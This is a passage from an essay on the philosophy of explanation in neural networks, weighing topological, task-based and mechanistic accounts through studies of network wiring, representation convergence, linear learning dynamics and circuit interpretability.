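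Nodes without outgoing links probably matter so much because they can create a bottleneck. In Stier and Granitzer's design, these nodes pass the signal on to the ten outputs. If there is only one of them, all the network's information about the image must reach the outputs as a single number. This bottleneck is also a feature of the topology, and it explains low accuracy more convincingly than eccentricity does.

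Stier and Granitzer fixed each graph before training, so accuracy cannot have influenced the wiring. However, they changed whole graphs at once, so the experiment cannot show what any one property contributes. Someone could test Rabiza's explanation by rewiring the graphs to vary eccentricity while keeping the four counts the same.

Researchers can also keep the wiring and change the weights. *Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks* (2020) examined sparse networks from four algorithms, including "lottery tickets", the subnetworks that remain after researchers prune a trained network. With new random starting weights, the lottery tickets performed about as well as randomly wired networks on a standard set of small colour images, so their wiring alone gave no advantage.

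### A loop of edge filters

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) report the most direct manipulation in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*. They trained 100 networks on MNIST, each with 64 filters in its first layer. Each filter had three by three weights, so they could treat the 6,400 filters as points in nine-dimensional space. They kept the 30% of points in the densest regions and found that these formed a loop. Each point on the loop was an edge detector, a filter that responds to a boundary between light and dark, and the orientation of the edge rotated through a full circle around the loop.

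The original results are mixed, although Rabiza describes the loop as appearing reliably across architectures, depths, datasets and stages of training. The loop was the dominant structure in 11 of the 12 layers that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson mapped in VGG16, a large image network. In networks trained on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 colour images, the first-layer filters instead formed five clusters, with no significant loop by the end of training. A loop had appeared after 400 training steps but had broken up by 500.

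Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson then trained three groups of networks on MNIST. The first group had first-layer filters fixed at even intervals around an ideal loop, the second had fixed random filters, and the third had filters that were trained as usual. All three reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. The researchers then tested the networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, without training them on it. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 28% with the loop filters, 12% with random filters and 11% with ordinary training, compared with 10% for random guessing. In other tests, adding the outputs of the ideal filters to the images as extra input made training about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN.

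The benefit looks real, although there were only three runs and 28% is still poor. Rabiza takes the experiment to show that adding the loop is sufficient for better performance, while noting that nobody removed a loop from a network that had already learned one. But besides adding the loop, fixing the filters gave the network clean edge detectors for every direction, which the random filters did not provide.

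A further control could test whether the improvement comes from the loop or from what the filters detect. Rotating the nine-dimensional space leaves the distances between filters unchanged, so the rotated filters form the same loop, with the same lifetime, but in general they no longer detect edges. If the loop explains the improvement, the rotated filters should work just as well. If they do not, the explanation lies in what the filters detect, and the loop is only a consequence of having edges at every angle.

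In *the world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a model of a car moving through a valley. When the researchers shifted the model's activations in a straight line from one car position to another, the output became garbled on the way. Sometimes the line crossed the activation for an unrelated position, and the car jumped there. The arrangement of the activations explains why this way of steering fails, but the explanation may not be topological in the strict mathematical sense, because a curved line has the same topology as a straight one.

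### Candidate explanations

Rabiza cautiously concludes that most of the studies, judged by the schema, provide only "candidate explanations", which suggest but do not establish that the behaviour depends on the topology. Rabiza also sets aside cases where this dependence holds merely by construction, such as a classifier whose rule assigns labels according to how similar the nodes' connections are.

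A mathematical argument shows that the enclosed classes satisfy T3. Rabiza's best examples of satisfying it by intervention are graph neural networks, which take a graph as input. For example, such a network might predict that a person will play basketball because they are linked to a group of friends who play ball games. The tool CF-GNNExplainer searches for the smallest set of links whose deletion changes the prediction, and reruns the network to confirm the change. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on topology, but the topology is that of the input data. It explains one prediction and does not show how the trained network is organised.

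Rabiza suggests that interventions are rare because a topological property arises from many parts together, so changing it also changes other properties. This is a difficulty for eccentricity, but less of one for the loop of filters, because a rotation would keep the topology while changing other properties.

### Whether topology explains apart from causes

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of explanation this would be. Mechanists such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel treat topological explanations as mechanistic ones that focus on how the parts are organised. Autonomists hold that some topological explanations are not mechanistic. Kostić and Halffman see a form of "imperialism" in the claim that all explanation in neuroscience is ultimately mechanistic. They searched about 2.2 million neuroscience papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that topological explanations had become more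 common and that talk of mechanisms was abundant. The search measured how neuroscientists write, so a mechanist could accept the result and still say that the topological wording describes a mechanism.

Kostić and Khalifa make the dispute more precise by stating what a mechanist would have to show. A topological explanation counts as mechanistic if it meets four requirements:

- The nodes stand for the parts of a mechanism or their activities.
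- The links stand for interactions between them.
- The model specifies how these are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon.
- The phenomenon is at a higher level than the parts.

The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* meets all four. Its nodes are neurons, its links are the connections between them, and its small-world wiring explains how efficiently the whole system passes on information. Kostić and Khalifa therefore accept that some topological explanations are mechanistic.

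Kostić and Khalifa's counterexample is a study of the macaque brain by Adachi and others. Some regions of the cortex have correlated activity even though they are connected only through a third region. To explain how much such pairs contribute to the brain's overall pattern of correlations, Adachi and others used the frequency of certain three-node patterns in the anatomical network. Kostić and Khalifa grant that the nodes and links represent a mechanism, but they argue that the explanation fails the last two requirements. The frequency of these patterns is a property of the whole network, and the correlations are between the regions that are its nodes, so the study does not obviously explain a whole by its parts.

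The same test gives an awkward result for Rabiza's examples. In the enclosed-classes case, the nodes are units, the links carry signals between them, and the failure belongs to the whole network, so a mechanist can count the explanation as mechanistic. Stier and Granitzer's bottleneck is similar. Corneanu and colleagues' measures do not qualify as mechanistic, because their links are correlations, which Kostić and Khalifa insist are not interactions. The topological explanation that is most clearly independent of mechanisms is therefore among those with the weakest evidence that the network's behaviour depends on its topology.

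Rabiza accepts that some cases are mixed but maintains that topology "does the explanatory work". Rabiza calls such explanations non-causal partly because topological properties do not precede what they explain. That does not fit the experiments in which researchers fixed the graph or the filters before training and measured accuracy afterwards. On the interventionist view associated with Woodward, a variable is a cause of an outcome if changing the variable can change the outcome. Stronger experimental support for T3 therefore makes it harder to deny that the topology is a cause.

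The autonomists' case is stronger for proofs of impossibility. Tracing the signals through one failed network shows why that network gets the middle class wrong, but we need the argument about monotone functions to show that every network with one monotone unit per layer must fail, whatever its weights and depth. That argument still relies on a premise about how each unit responds to its input.

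## The view that task, data and training explain

An impossibility proof explains a failure by showing that no network of some kind can do the task. Knowing that only a few can do it can also be informative. On the third view, a trained network has a property because nearly all networks that do the same task have it. This explanation doesn't require finding the parts that produce the property, but it does require showing that networks which do the task without it are rare.

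Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend this kind of explanation with a case from vision research. Researchers trained networks to name the objects in photographs, without using any brain recordings. The networks' hidden layers still predicted how neurons in three visual areas of monkeys respond to new images, at least as well as models fitted directly to the recordings. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers paired with the wrong brain area all did worse. Cao and Yamins conclude that recognising objects is so demanding that evolution and training independently arrived at similar solutions.

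They picture every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a landscape, with height representing performance. If the landscape has a single peak, any system that performs well must have the features found there. If it has many peaks far apart, which one a system occupies depends mostly on accidents of its history. Its features are then enough for the task, but the task does not explain why it has these features rather than others.

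### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Under Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A's solutions are then a subset of B's, so A cannot have more solutions than B. In their example, far more networks can tell apart two simple shapes on a grey background than can sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

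Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, but they draw practical advice from it. They think the common practice of studying the simplest version of a task first can mislead, because a simple task has many solutions that would not appear in a system built for the real task. They recommend using the difficult task from the start, or pairing the simple task with a network only just large enough to solve it.

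The principle does not establish that the remaining solutions are alike. Suppose 1,000 networks solve an easy task, and half of them are modular. A harder task might leave ten networks, all modular, or it might leave five that are modular and five that are not. The task explains modularity only if most of the remaining networks are modular. Even then, it explains little if nearly all networks are modular whether or not they can do the task. Training may also find some solutions much more often than others, so a count of solutions has to weight each one by how easily training reaches it.

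Cao and Yamins take it as a sign of a strong constraint when the same solution arises independently more than once. For example, fins evolved in several lineages of swimming animals, which suggests that swimming favours them. A structure shared within a single lineage is weaker evidence, since its members may have inherited it. Cao and Yamins accept that some structures may have no explanation beyond historical accident.

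Trained networks are easier to study in this respect because researchers can repeat the training with new random starting values, as Chughtai and colleagues did for tasks like modular addition. The task and training can explain features that recur across runs, such as the waves, better than those that vary, such as the waves' frequencies.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, of how training selects a solution. The slope of the loss moves a network through the space of possible weights during training, as forces move objects through physical space. The theory would start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It would mostly concern averages over many weights or examples, much as the theory of gases deals with pressure rather than the path of each molecule.

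Supporters of this view count some empirical laws among its successes. For example, the loss on new data falls as a power law in the amount of computation, data and parameters, so each tenfold increase in one of these multiplies the loss by roughly the same factor, within limits. The law is useful for planning, but nobody can yet reliably calculate its exponent in advance from the data and the architecture. Supporters also point to scaling rules that let engineers choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one.

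A third result comes closer to a full explanation. When researchers use the whole dataset at every training step, the sharpest curvature of the loss around the current weights typically rises and then stays near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Along a direction with curvature h, the loss at a distance x from a minimum is roughly hx²/2 above its lowest value, and one step changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η (200 for η = 0.01), each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In a real network, these growing oscillations move the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

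The account passes the test of counterfactual dependence, because changing the learning rate moved the plateau to the predicted level in experiments on three architectures. It also requires no knowledge of what the network computes. But Simon and colleagues say that researchers still lack a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for features and circuits, to biology, rather than presenting them as rivals. Circuit researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations and that a behaviour depends on a limited set of components. A theory of learning could show when such assumptions hold, and circuit research gives theorists findings to explain, such as the waves in addition networks. Simon and colleagues concede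 that their theory would be too low-level to settle questions about meaning by itself.

### An exact case

The deep linear network is one of their main examples. Its units only compute weighted sums of their inputs, so two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ turn an input x into W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same thing, because the product of two matrices is another matrix. But the two-layer network learns differently, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

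Suppose the network receives the name of a living thing and must give its properties, such as that a canary can fly or an oak has bark. The correlations between names and properties can be split into patterns, or modes. One mode links the contrast between animals and plants to the properties that distinguish them, and another does the same for birds and fish. Each mode has a strength, s, which is larger for broad distinctions because they account for more of the data.

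Under suitable conditions, each mode develops on its own, like a chain of two weights w₁ and w₂ whose product a has to reach s. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

T dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

T dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Here T is a time constant, which is longer when the learning rate is smaller. If the weights start out equal, the two equations combine into

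T da/dt = 2a(s − a)

and the solution, starting from a0, is

a(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a0)

Growth is very slow at first, because both weights are tiny and each one's change depends on the size of the other. It then accelerates, and it levels off as a approaches s. Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which the mode reaches half strength:

t = (T/2s) ln(s/a0 − 1)

With a0 = 0.001, this is about 1.04T for a mode of strength 4 and 3.45T for a mode of strength 1. The stronger mode passes 90% of its final strength by 1.32T, while the weaker one does not reach 10% until after 2.3T. The network therefore learns in stages, starting with the broad distinction, even though the data and the learning rule stay the same.

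The formulas also show that the stages depend on the network's depth and on the starting value a0. A single-layer network has only one weight per mode, with no second weight to hold back its growth, so both modes reach half strength at about 0.69T and the stages disappear. Starting the two-layer network from a0 = 0.000001 changes the half-strength times to 1.90T and 6.91T. This roughly doubles the gap between the stages, but each mode still takes as long as before to rise from 10% to 90%.

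*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives a less obvious result from the same equations. Partway through training, the network's score for the claim that salmon can fly rises, because the network has learnt that salmon are animals, and some animals in the data fly, but it has not yet learnt to separate fish from birds. The score falls once it does. A single-layer network never makes this temporary mistake.

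One can reach all of these conclusions without inspecting any units. The theory could not identify a unit that carries the contrast between birds and fish, because it determines the hidden activity only up to a rotation, which can spread a mode such as this contrast over the units in any number of ways.

### What the exact case leaves out

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the learning rate is small, and that the starting weights are small and arranged so that the modes do not interact. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks without this arrangement, started from small random weights, still followed the formula reasonably well. So did networks whose units had an S-shaped response, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

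The agreement fails badly for the addition network from the beginning. Over all the pairs, neither number alone gives any information about the answer, because every remainder is equally likely whatever that number is. All the modes that distinguish one number from another therefore have zero strength, and a linear network that receives the two numbers as separate inputs can do no better than guess. The transformer succeeds by combining the two numbers in a nonlinear way, which the correlations between single inputs and answers do not capture.

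There is thus no general way to work out a nonlinear network's stages of learning from a list of mode strengths. Simon and colleagues mention several solvable models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but they say that each covers only part of the subject and that the models share no common framework.

Even in a linear network, the task alone determines little about the hidden layer. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the ways a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible error. If two weights in a chain must multiply to 4, they can be 2 and 2, or 0.1 and 40. In a larger network, almost any distortion of the hidden activity is possible as long as the next layer reverses it. They chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of the items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's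 answers on the training items.

A further requirement can remove this freedom. Suppose inputs have a typical size of 1 and random errors of typical size 0.01 affect both weights in the chain. The average squared error in the output is then about 0.0001(w₁² + w₂²), which is 0.0008 for weights of 2 and 2, but 0.16 for weights of 0.1 and 40. Errors in the input have the same effect with either pair, because both pairs multiply them by 4.

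Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this. In a linear network that is as robust as possible to noise in its weights, the training data determine how similar the network's representations of different items are to one another. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data requires this. Their simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern.

This poses a problem for an explanation based on task difficulty, because the restriction here comes from a penalty on the weights. Weight decay had a similar effect in the addition network. Small starting weights can also restrict what a network learns. In the analysis by Saxe and colleagues, they fix the hidden representation except for its rotation. Researchers can easily test a pressure of this kind by adding it to training or removing it.

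### Whether separate networks converge

If task, data and training largely determine what a network learns, networks trained separately should resemble one another. In 2024 Huh and others proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture, data and objective. Part of the evidence was that better language models have representations of captions that more closely resemble vision models' representations of the matching pictures.

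The strength of the evidence depends on how similarity is measured. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes every pair of inputs, calculates how similar their representations are within each network, and compares the two full sets of results. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only the few inputs closest to each input in each network, and counts how many of these neighbours the two networks share.

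*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater width and depth can each make larger networks score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Width affects CKA, whose chance level for unrelated representations grows roughly with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of test inputs. The chance level for nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, or just under 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 30-layer networks give 900.

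To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold above about 95% of the shuffled scores, changed any real score that did not exceed it to zero, and rescaled the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a real score of 0.6 would become (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

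Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models placed more of the same inputs close together as vision models did, but did not match them better on the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

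A correlation of 0.85 means that agreement rises with ability, but the agreement itself may still be low. The figure of 0.45 is still above zero, although Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. They stress that similarity has no natural scale, so their method can detect agreement beyond chance but cannot prove convergence.

Later work has tried to identify more exactly what the networks share. Nearest-neighbour comparison is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances and local measures that use them. The global measure uses persistent homology to track how separate groups of points merge, rather than to detect loops. The paper concludes that the networks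 share structure more than geometry.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) goes further and treats similarity as a set of criteria, so two networks can meet some and not others. In its theory, the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria separately trained networks reliably meet. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in models that satisfied the theory's assumptions, but results in trained networks that did not satisfy them contradicted several of the predictions.

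### Task, data or architecture

Networks can resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with their task. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their average CKA similarity was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, so training had made them less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to the transformer architecture and the shared statistics of language, rather than to a common model of reality.

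Untrained networks can be so alike because the similarity that a wide random network assigns to two inputs is an average over many random units. By the law of large numbers, two such networks with the same architecture have nearly the same average. Simon and colleagues mention this effect, which requires no learning, as a proven source of convergence in simplified settings.

But the score could fall from 0.864 to 0.612 even if training creates new similarities from the data, because training could also erase similarities that come from the architecture. A single score cannot separate the two effects. Architecture is also a poor explanation for agreement between vision and language models. An untrained vision model groups pictures by something like colour and layout, and an untrained language model groups captions by their words, so there is little reason to expect the same neighbours in both.

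Shared data are a more plausible explanation in that case. Pictures and captions describe the same things, so a network that captures the regularities in either may place dogs near wolves. Some of the vision models in the study by Gröger and colleagues had a more direct link to language. CLIP, for example, learnt by matching images to captions, so its agreement with language models is not surprising. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a measured representation depends on the test inputs as well as the model, and that researchers have not agreed on what the supposed common target is.

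None of this refutes the general view, which includes data and architecture in the explanation. Cao and Yamins, for example, appeal to both the demands of object recognition and the limits of a type of architecture. But similarity between networks cannot show which factor is responsible. To find out, researchers would have to change one factor at a time, for instance by training the same architecture on the same images for different tasks, and compare the results with untrained networks and shuffled inputs.

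Even strong convergence would leave much of a network's organisation unexplained. Two networks can give every input the same nearest neighbours and still compute those representations with different circuits. Braun and colleagues showed that the same hidden representations can also support different functions, because the next layer can use them in different ways. Convergence also doesn't establish whether language models divide tasks among their components in the same way. Testing that requires intervening on the components.

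## The view that a principle explains only through a mechanism

Mechanists hold that researchers need to find a network's components and intervene on them to arrive at an explanation, not just to check one. A design principle, a pattern of wiring or a fact about the task may be true and useful, but on this view it explains a property only insofar as it describes the parts that produce the property. Mechanists first made this case in biology, partly by reinterpreting Braillard's own example, and philosophers and interpretability researchers have since argued for mechanistic explanation of AI.

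### Principles as abstract mechanisms

In *Design Principles and Mechanistic Explanation*, Fang argues that a design principle is a mechanism described with most of the detail left out. Other philosophers had already expressed similar ideas, though often only implicitly. Fang starts from a minimal definition that most mechanists accept, in which a mechanism has four elements: a phenomenon to explain, parts, activities of those parts, and an organisation in space and time. On this definition, anything with all four is a mechanism, however abstractly it is described.

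Fang's test case is the multilayer perceptron, the arrangement of layered units on which many artificial networks rely. Living cells contain it too. In a kinase cascade, enzymes called kinases activate the kinases in the next layer by attaching phosphate groups to them, while other enzymes constantly remove the groups. If X₁ and X₂ are the active fractions of two kinases, between 0 and 1, a kinase in the next layer switches on when

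w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ > θ

With a threshold θ of 1 and both weights at 0.7, the kinase needs both inputs, because one alone contributes at most 0.7. With both weights at 2, either input is enough once it is more than half active. A third-layer kinase can combine the responses of two second-layer kinases, switching on only where their ranges of activation overlap if it needs both, or across both ranges if either is enough.

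All four elements of a mechanism are present, and each term in the formula stands for a causal interaction. Changing a weight changes the response, as when a mutation alters how readily a kinase acts on its target. Braillard's claim that design explanations are non-causal is therefore wrong in this case. Generality does not distinguish design explanations from mechanistic ones either, since biologists describe a mechanism when they say that DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein, without naming any particular gene. Fang draws on Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, who argued in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013) that an abstract model of connections can pick out the pattern of causes that makes a difference to a system's behaviour.

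However, Fang's examples favour this view, because both the cascade and a second example, an incoherent feedforward loop that speeds up a cell's response, are wiring diagrams whose links are plainly causal. Fang leaves open whether some principles explain non-causally, and discusses integral feedback, the main example on Braillard's side, only in notes.

Even if the argument succeeds, it changes little for people who explain by principles. If any abstract pattern of causes counts as a mechanism, they can keep working as they do and call their explanations mechanistic, without identifying a single enzyme or neuron. They can also argue that an explanation sometimes works because it leaves out the parts. The derivation of exact adaptation shows that adaptation doesn't depend on most of the chemistry, which is why it persists when the chemistry changes. Fang accepts that abstraction can be indispensable,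 and rejects an older mechanist view that abstract descriptions are only steps toward complete ones.

The perceptron also illustrates the limits of a very general principle. Transformers and most other networks contain perceptron layers, and the principle helps to explain why they can all compute complicated functions. It does not explain why one network adds numbers using waves while another memorises a table, because that difference lies in the learned weights.

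### Chemotaxis as a search for a mechanism

Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, makes the stronger claim that a principle alone explains no particular system. On this account, biologists characterise a phenomenon, construct abstract models of what might produce it, and then test the models by experiment. A design principle helps them construct the models by eliminating candidates. Matthiessen cites Yi and colleagues in support, who expected further results like theirs on integral feedback to help biologists "greatly narrow their search for specific mechanisms".

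The principle leaves much unexplained. When the bacterium's receptors are active, they cause a protein called CheA to pass phosphate groups to another, CheY, which then binds to the motor and makes the cell tumble. A third protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY. A biologist who knows this pathway would expect a bacterium without CheZ to tumble more, but the equation for integral feedback does not include CheZ. Matthiessen concludes that researchers who know only the principle cannot understand even the most basic effects of interfering with the cell.

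Details can also determine whether the principle applies. Barkai and Leibler left phosphate transfer out of their model. Matthiessen reports that when other modellers put it back, adaptation was no longer perfect if the enzyme CheR worked at full capacity on receptors both with and without attractant, as the original model requires. Some biologists also doubt that individual bacteria adapt perfectly, since their behaviour fluctuates a lot even in constant surroundings.

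*Bacillus subtilis* raises a further difficulty. It has three adaptation systems, and removing any two severely impairs its movement. Biologists who had earlier pointed out that it shares design principles with *E. coli* still called it an open question why it needs three systems when *E. coli* needs one. Braillard wanted principles to explain why a cell has one organisation rather than another, and in Matthiessen's view this principle does not. A defender could narrow the principle and answer that it explains only why the cell has feedback, not how many systems provide it.

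Matthiessen's most serious charge is that the design explanation is circular, because it explains *E. coli*'s integral feedback by its exact adaptation, and its exact adaptation by its integral feedback.

The charge of circularity is right about the answer to the first question. A surveyor can work out the height of a flagpole from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, exact adaptation may give a biologist good reason to believe that the feedback exists without explaining how it arose. Explaining that requires the history of the bacterium's evolution or, for a network, of its training. The answer to the second question is not circular, because the feedback explains why adaptation is exact and why it stays exact when enzyme amounts change.

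Biologists needed chemistry to discover that *E. coli* has this feedback, but the evidence for an explanation need not be part of the explanation. Someone can ask why adaptation is exact without asking how the cell achieves it. Matthiessen objects that the principle would then explain the bacterium and an accurate thermostat in the same way, when a science ought to distinguish them. It should do so when explaining how each one works, but we would expect a question about what they have in common to have the same answer for both.

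### Principles chosen after the fact

A further objection comes from evolutionary biology. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists who divided an organism into traits and explained each as the best solution to some problem. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support the dome of St Mark's in Venice. A dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces whether or not the architects want them. Artists filled the ones at St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were designed for them.

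Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection produces adaptations, but they objected to how biologists explained traits. When one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists would replace it with another and accept the new one because it was plausible. They seldom considered whether the trait was a by-product of growth or a result of chance.

Researchers can easily fall into the same habit with trained networks. Suppose they find that a language model handles grammar with a small, separate group of components. They might say that training favours separation because it stops tasks from interfering with each other. If they had found grammar spread across the whole model, they might have said that training favours sharing because it saves capacity. If researchers can pick whichever plausible account fits the result, no result can count against the claim that the organisation serves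 the task. The separate group could just as well be a by-product of the architecture or the random starting weights.

Neural network researchers can run checks that evolutionary biologists rarely can. They can retrain a network from new starting weights, examine an untrained one, or remove the pressure that supposedly shaped the trained network, as Nanda and colleagues did when they trained networks on addition without weight decay.

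The objection also doesn't apply to a principle if its predictions could easily have failed. Yi and colleagues predicted that if Barkai and Leibler's model turned out to be wrong, another mechanism was probably implementing integral feedback. This prediction was somewhat risky, though less than it seems, because many mechanisms might count as integral feedback. Saxe and colleagues took more risk by using their theory of linear networks to predict when a network will learn each distinction.

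The objection also applies to explanations based on circuits. A researcher can look at the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron, label the neuron, and then notice only the cases that fit the label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn of "just-so stories" that match a network's behaviour on some inputs without describing what goes on inside. Tracing a circuit therefore doesn't guard against such stories unless researchers also test their account of what its parts do.

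### The argument from safety

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a case in which researchers tested their account. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and it combines simple edge filters into lines and lines into curves.

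Olah and colleagues tested whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects by showing the network artificial curves. The responses did not depend on fill or colour. One member of the group then built a curve detector by hand, setting every weight according to the group's explanation. It responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed.

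The rebuilt detector shows that the proposed algorithm can produce the responses, but different weights can give the same outputs, so it does not show on its own that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm. The evidence for that comes from the connections Olah and colleagues had traced in the original network.

Kästner and Crook think safety depends on explanations of this kind. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so people who rely on it need to be able to anticipate what it will do in new situations. They also need to be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Many existing methods explain one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most affected the result. Kästner and Crook argue that no collection of such methods, applied separately, will reveal a system's functional organisation, meaning what its relevant components do and how they work together.

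Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images to text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand. A similar weakness could be dangerous in a system that scans luggage for weapons.

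CLIP's training data may also explain why it reads labels. CLIP learnt from images and text on the internet, where the words visible in a photograph often appear in its caption too. Someone who knew this could have suspected the weakness without examining the neurons. Examining them shows how the words affect the answer and where an engineer might intervene. The example therefore supports the claim that making a system safe can require knowledge of its mechanism more strongly than it supports the claim that only the mechanism explains the failure.

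Kästner and Crook allow that a relatively abstract description will sometimes be enough. They see no need to examine GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, since researchers can look for patterns that involve many parameters and recur throughout a model.

They rely on a general principle themselves when they address the worry that companies will release new models faster than anyone can analyse the old ones. They reply that findings may carry over from one model to another, partly because of Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. But the few remaining solutions may still differ, in which case each new model would need its own investigation.

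### What the definition of the field excludes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are:

- Model-level. They concern the network itself, which for a language model means the function from a text to probabilities for what comes next. Prompts, tools and the rule for choosing words belong to the larger system.
- Ontic. They refer to things that really exist in the network rather than to convenient fictions. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether.
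- Causal-mechanistic. They follow a continuous chain from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to something real but leaves out the steps.
- Falsifiable. Some possible observation would show them to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not discuss this term separately, but they want an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer, and a researcher can check whether it does.

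The third condition excludes several kinds of explanation that proponents of principles use. Telic explanations appeal to a purpose or function, such as "the heart exists to pump blood." Many design explanations also start from a function. Nomological explanations appeal to a general law, such as "the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated." The proof that addition networks with the largest margin use waves is probably nomological, since it derives the waves from a theorem and does not follow the signals through any network.

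Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude an account of grokking by Vikrant Varma and others. It says that networks switch to the general solution because it is more efficient than memorising, producing equally strong scores with smaller weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this account as non-ontic because it depends on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. That is open to dispute, since a car's fuel consumption is also a ratio that someone has to define, but it is a real fact about the car. It would also be odd if Nanda and colleagues' circuit counted as mechanistic interpretability while their similar explanation of why it replaced the memorised solution did not, as the exclusion might imply.

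Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely stipulate these exclusions. They defend the ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions by pointing to what researchers in the field already look for, and they call the focus on models a historical accident. They attach no value judgement to the word "mechanistic" and expect other kinds of interpretability to be useful. Their definition therefore implies only that someone who uses a design principle to explain a network is doing a different kind of research, and it gives no reason to deny that the principle explains.

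They do argue that a network contains something for mechanists to find. Their argument adapts one that philosophers use to defend the reality of electrons and other unobservable things. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, and this would be a miracle if their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. The argument gives some reason to expect real structure in a successful network, but it does not show that a list of components describes that structure best, since a general principle could also describe real structure.

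One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own examples shows that a complete causal chain is not enough for a good explanation. For any network and any input, a researcher can write down every multiplication and addition that produces the output. This record has no gaps and refers to nothing fictitious, but they say that it is neither concise nor illuminating. They also accept that low-level findings may not lead to higher-level ones, and mention that nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. A mechanist therefore needs some way to decide what to leave out, such as a derivation that shows which details make no difference.

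### What would count as a counterexample

A mechanist who agrees with Matthiessen should abandon this view if a principle could answer detailed questions about particular systems without any knowledge of their parts. Researchers could test this on trained networks that nobody has analysed, using a principle to predict how much accuracy each will lose under several kinds of damage. They would then damage the networks, trace their circuits, and check whether knowing the circuits would have improved the predictions. If it would not, the circuits were unnecessary for explaining how much accuracy the networks lost.

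The position in *Design Principles and Mechanistic Explanation* is harder to refute, because any principle that explains by describing causal organisation would count as an abstract mechanism. A counterexample would have to be a principle that explains something without describing any causal organisation. Proofs that no network of a certain kind can do a task come closest to this, but even they need a premise about how each unit responds to its input.

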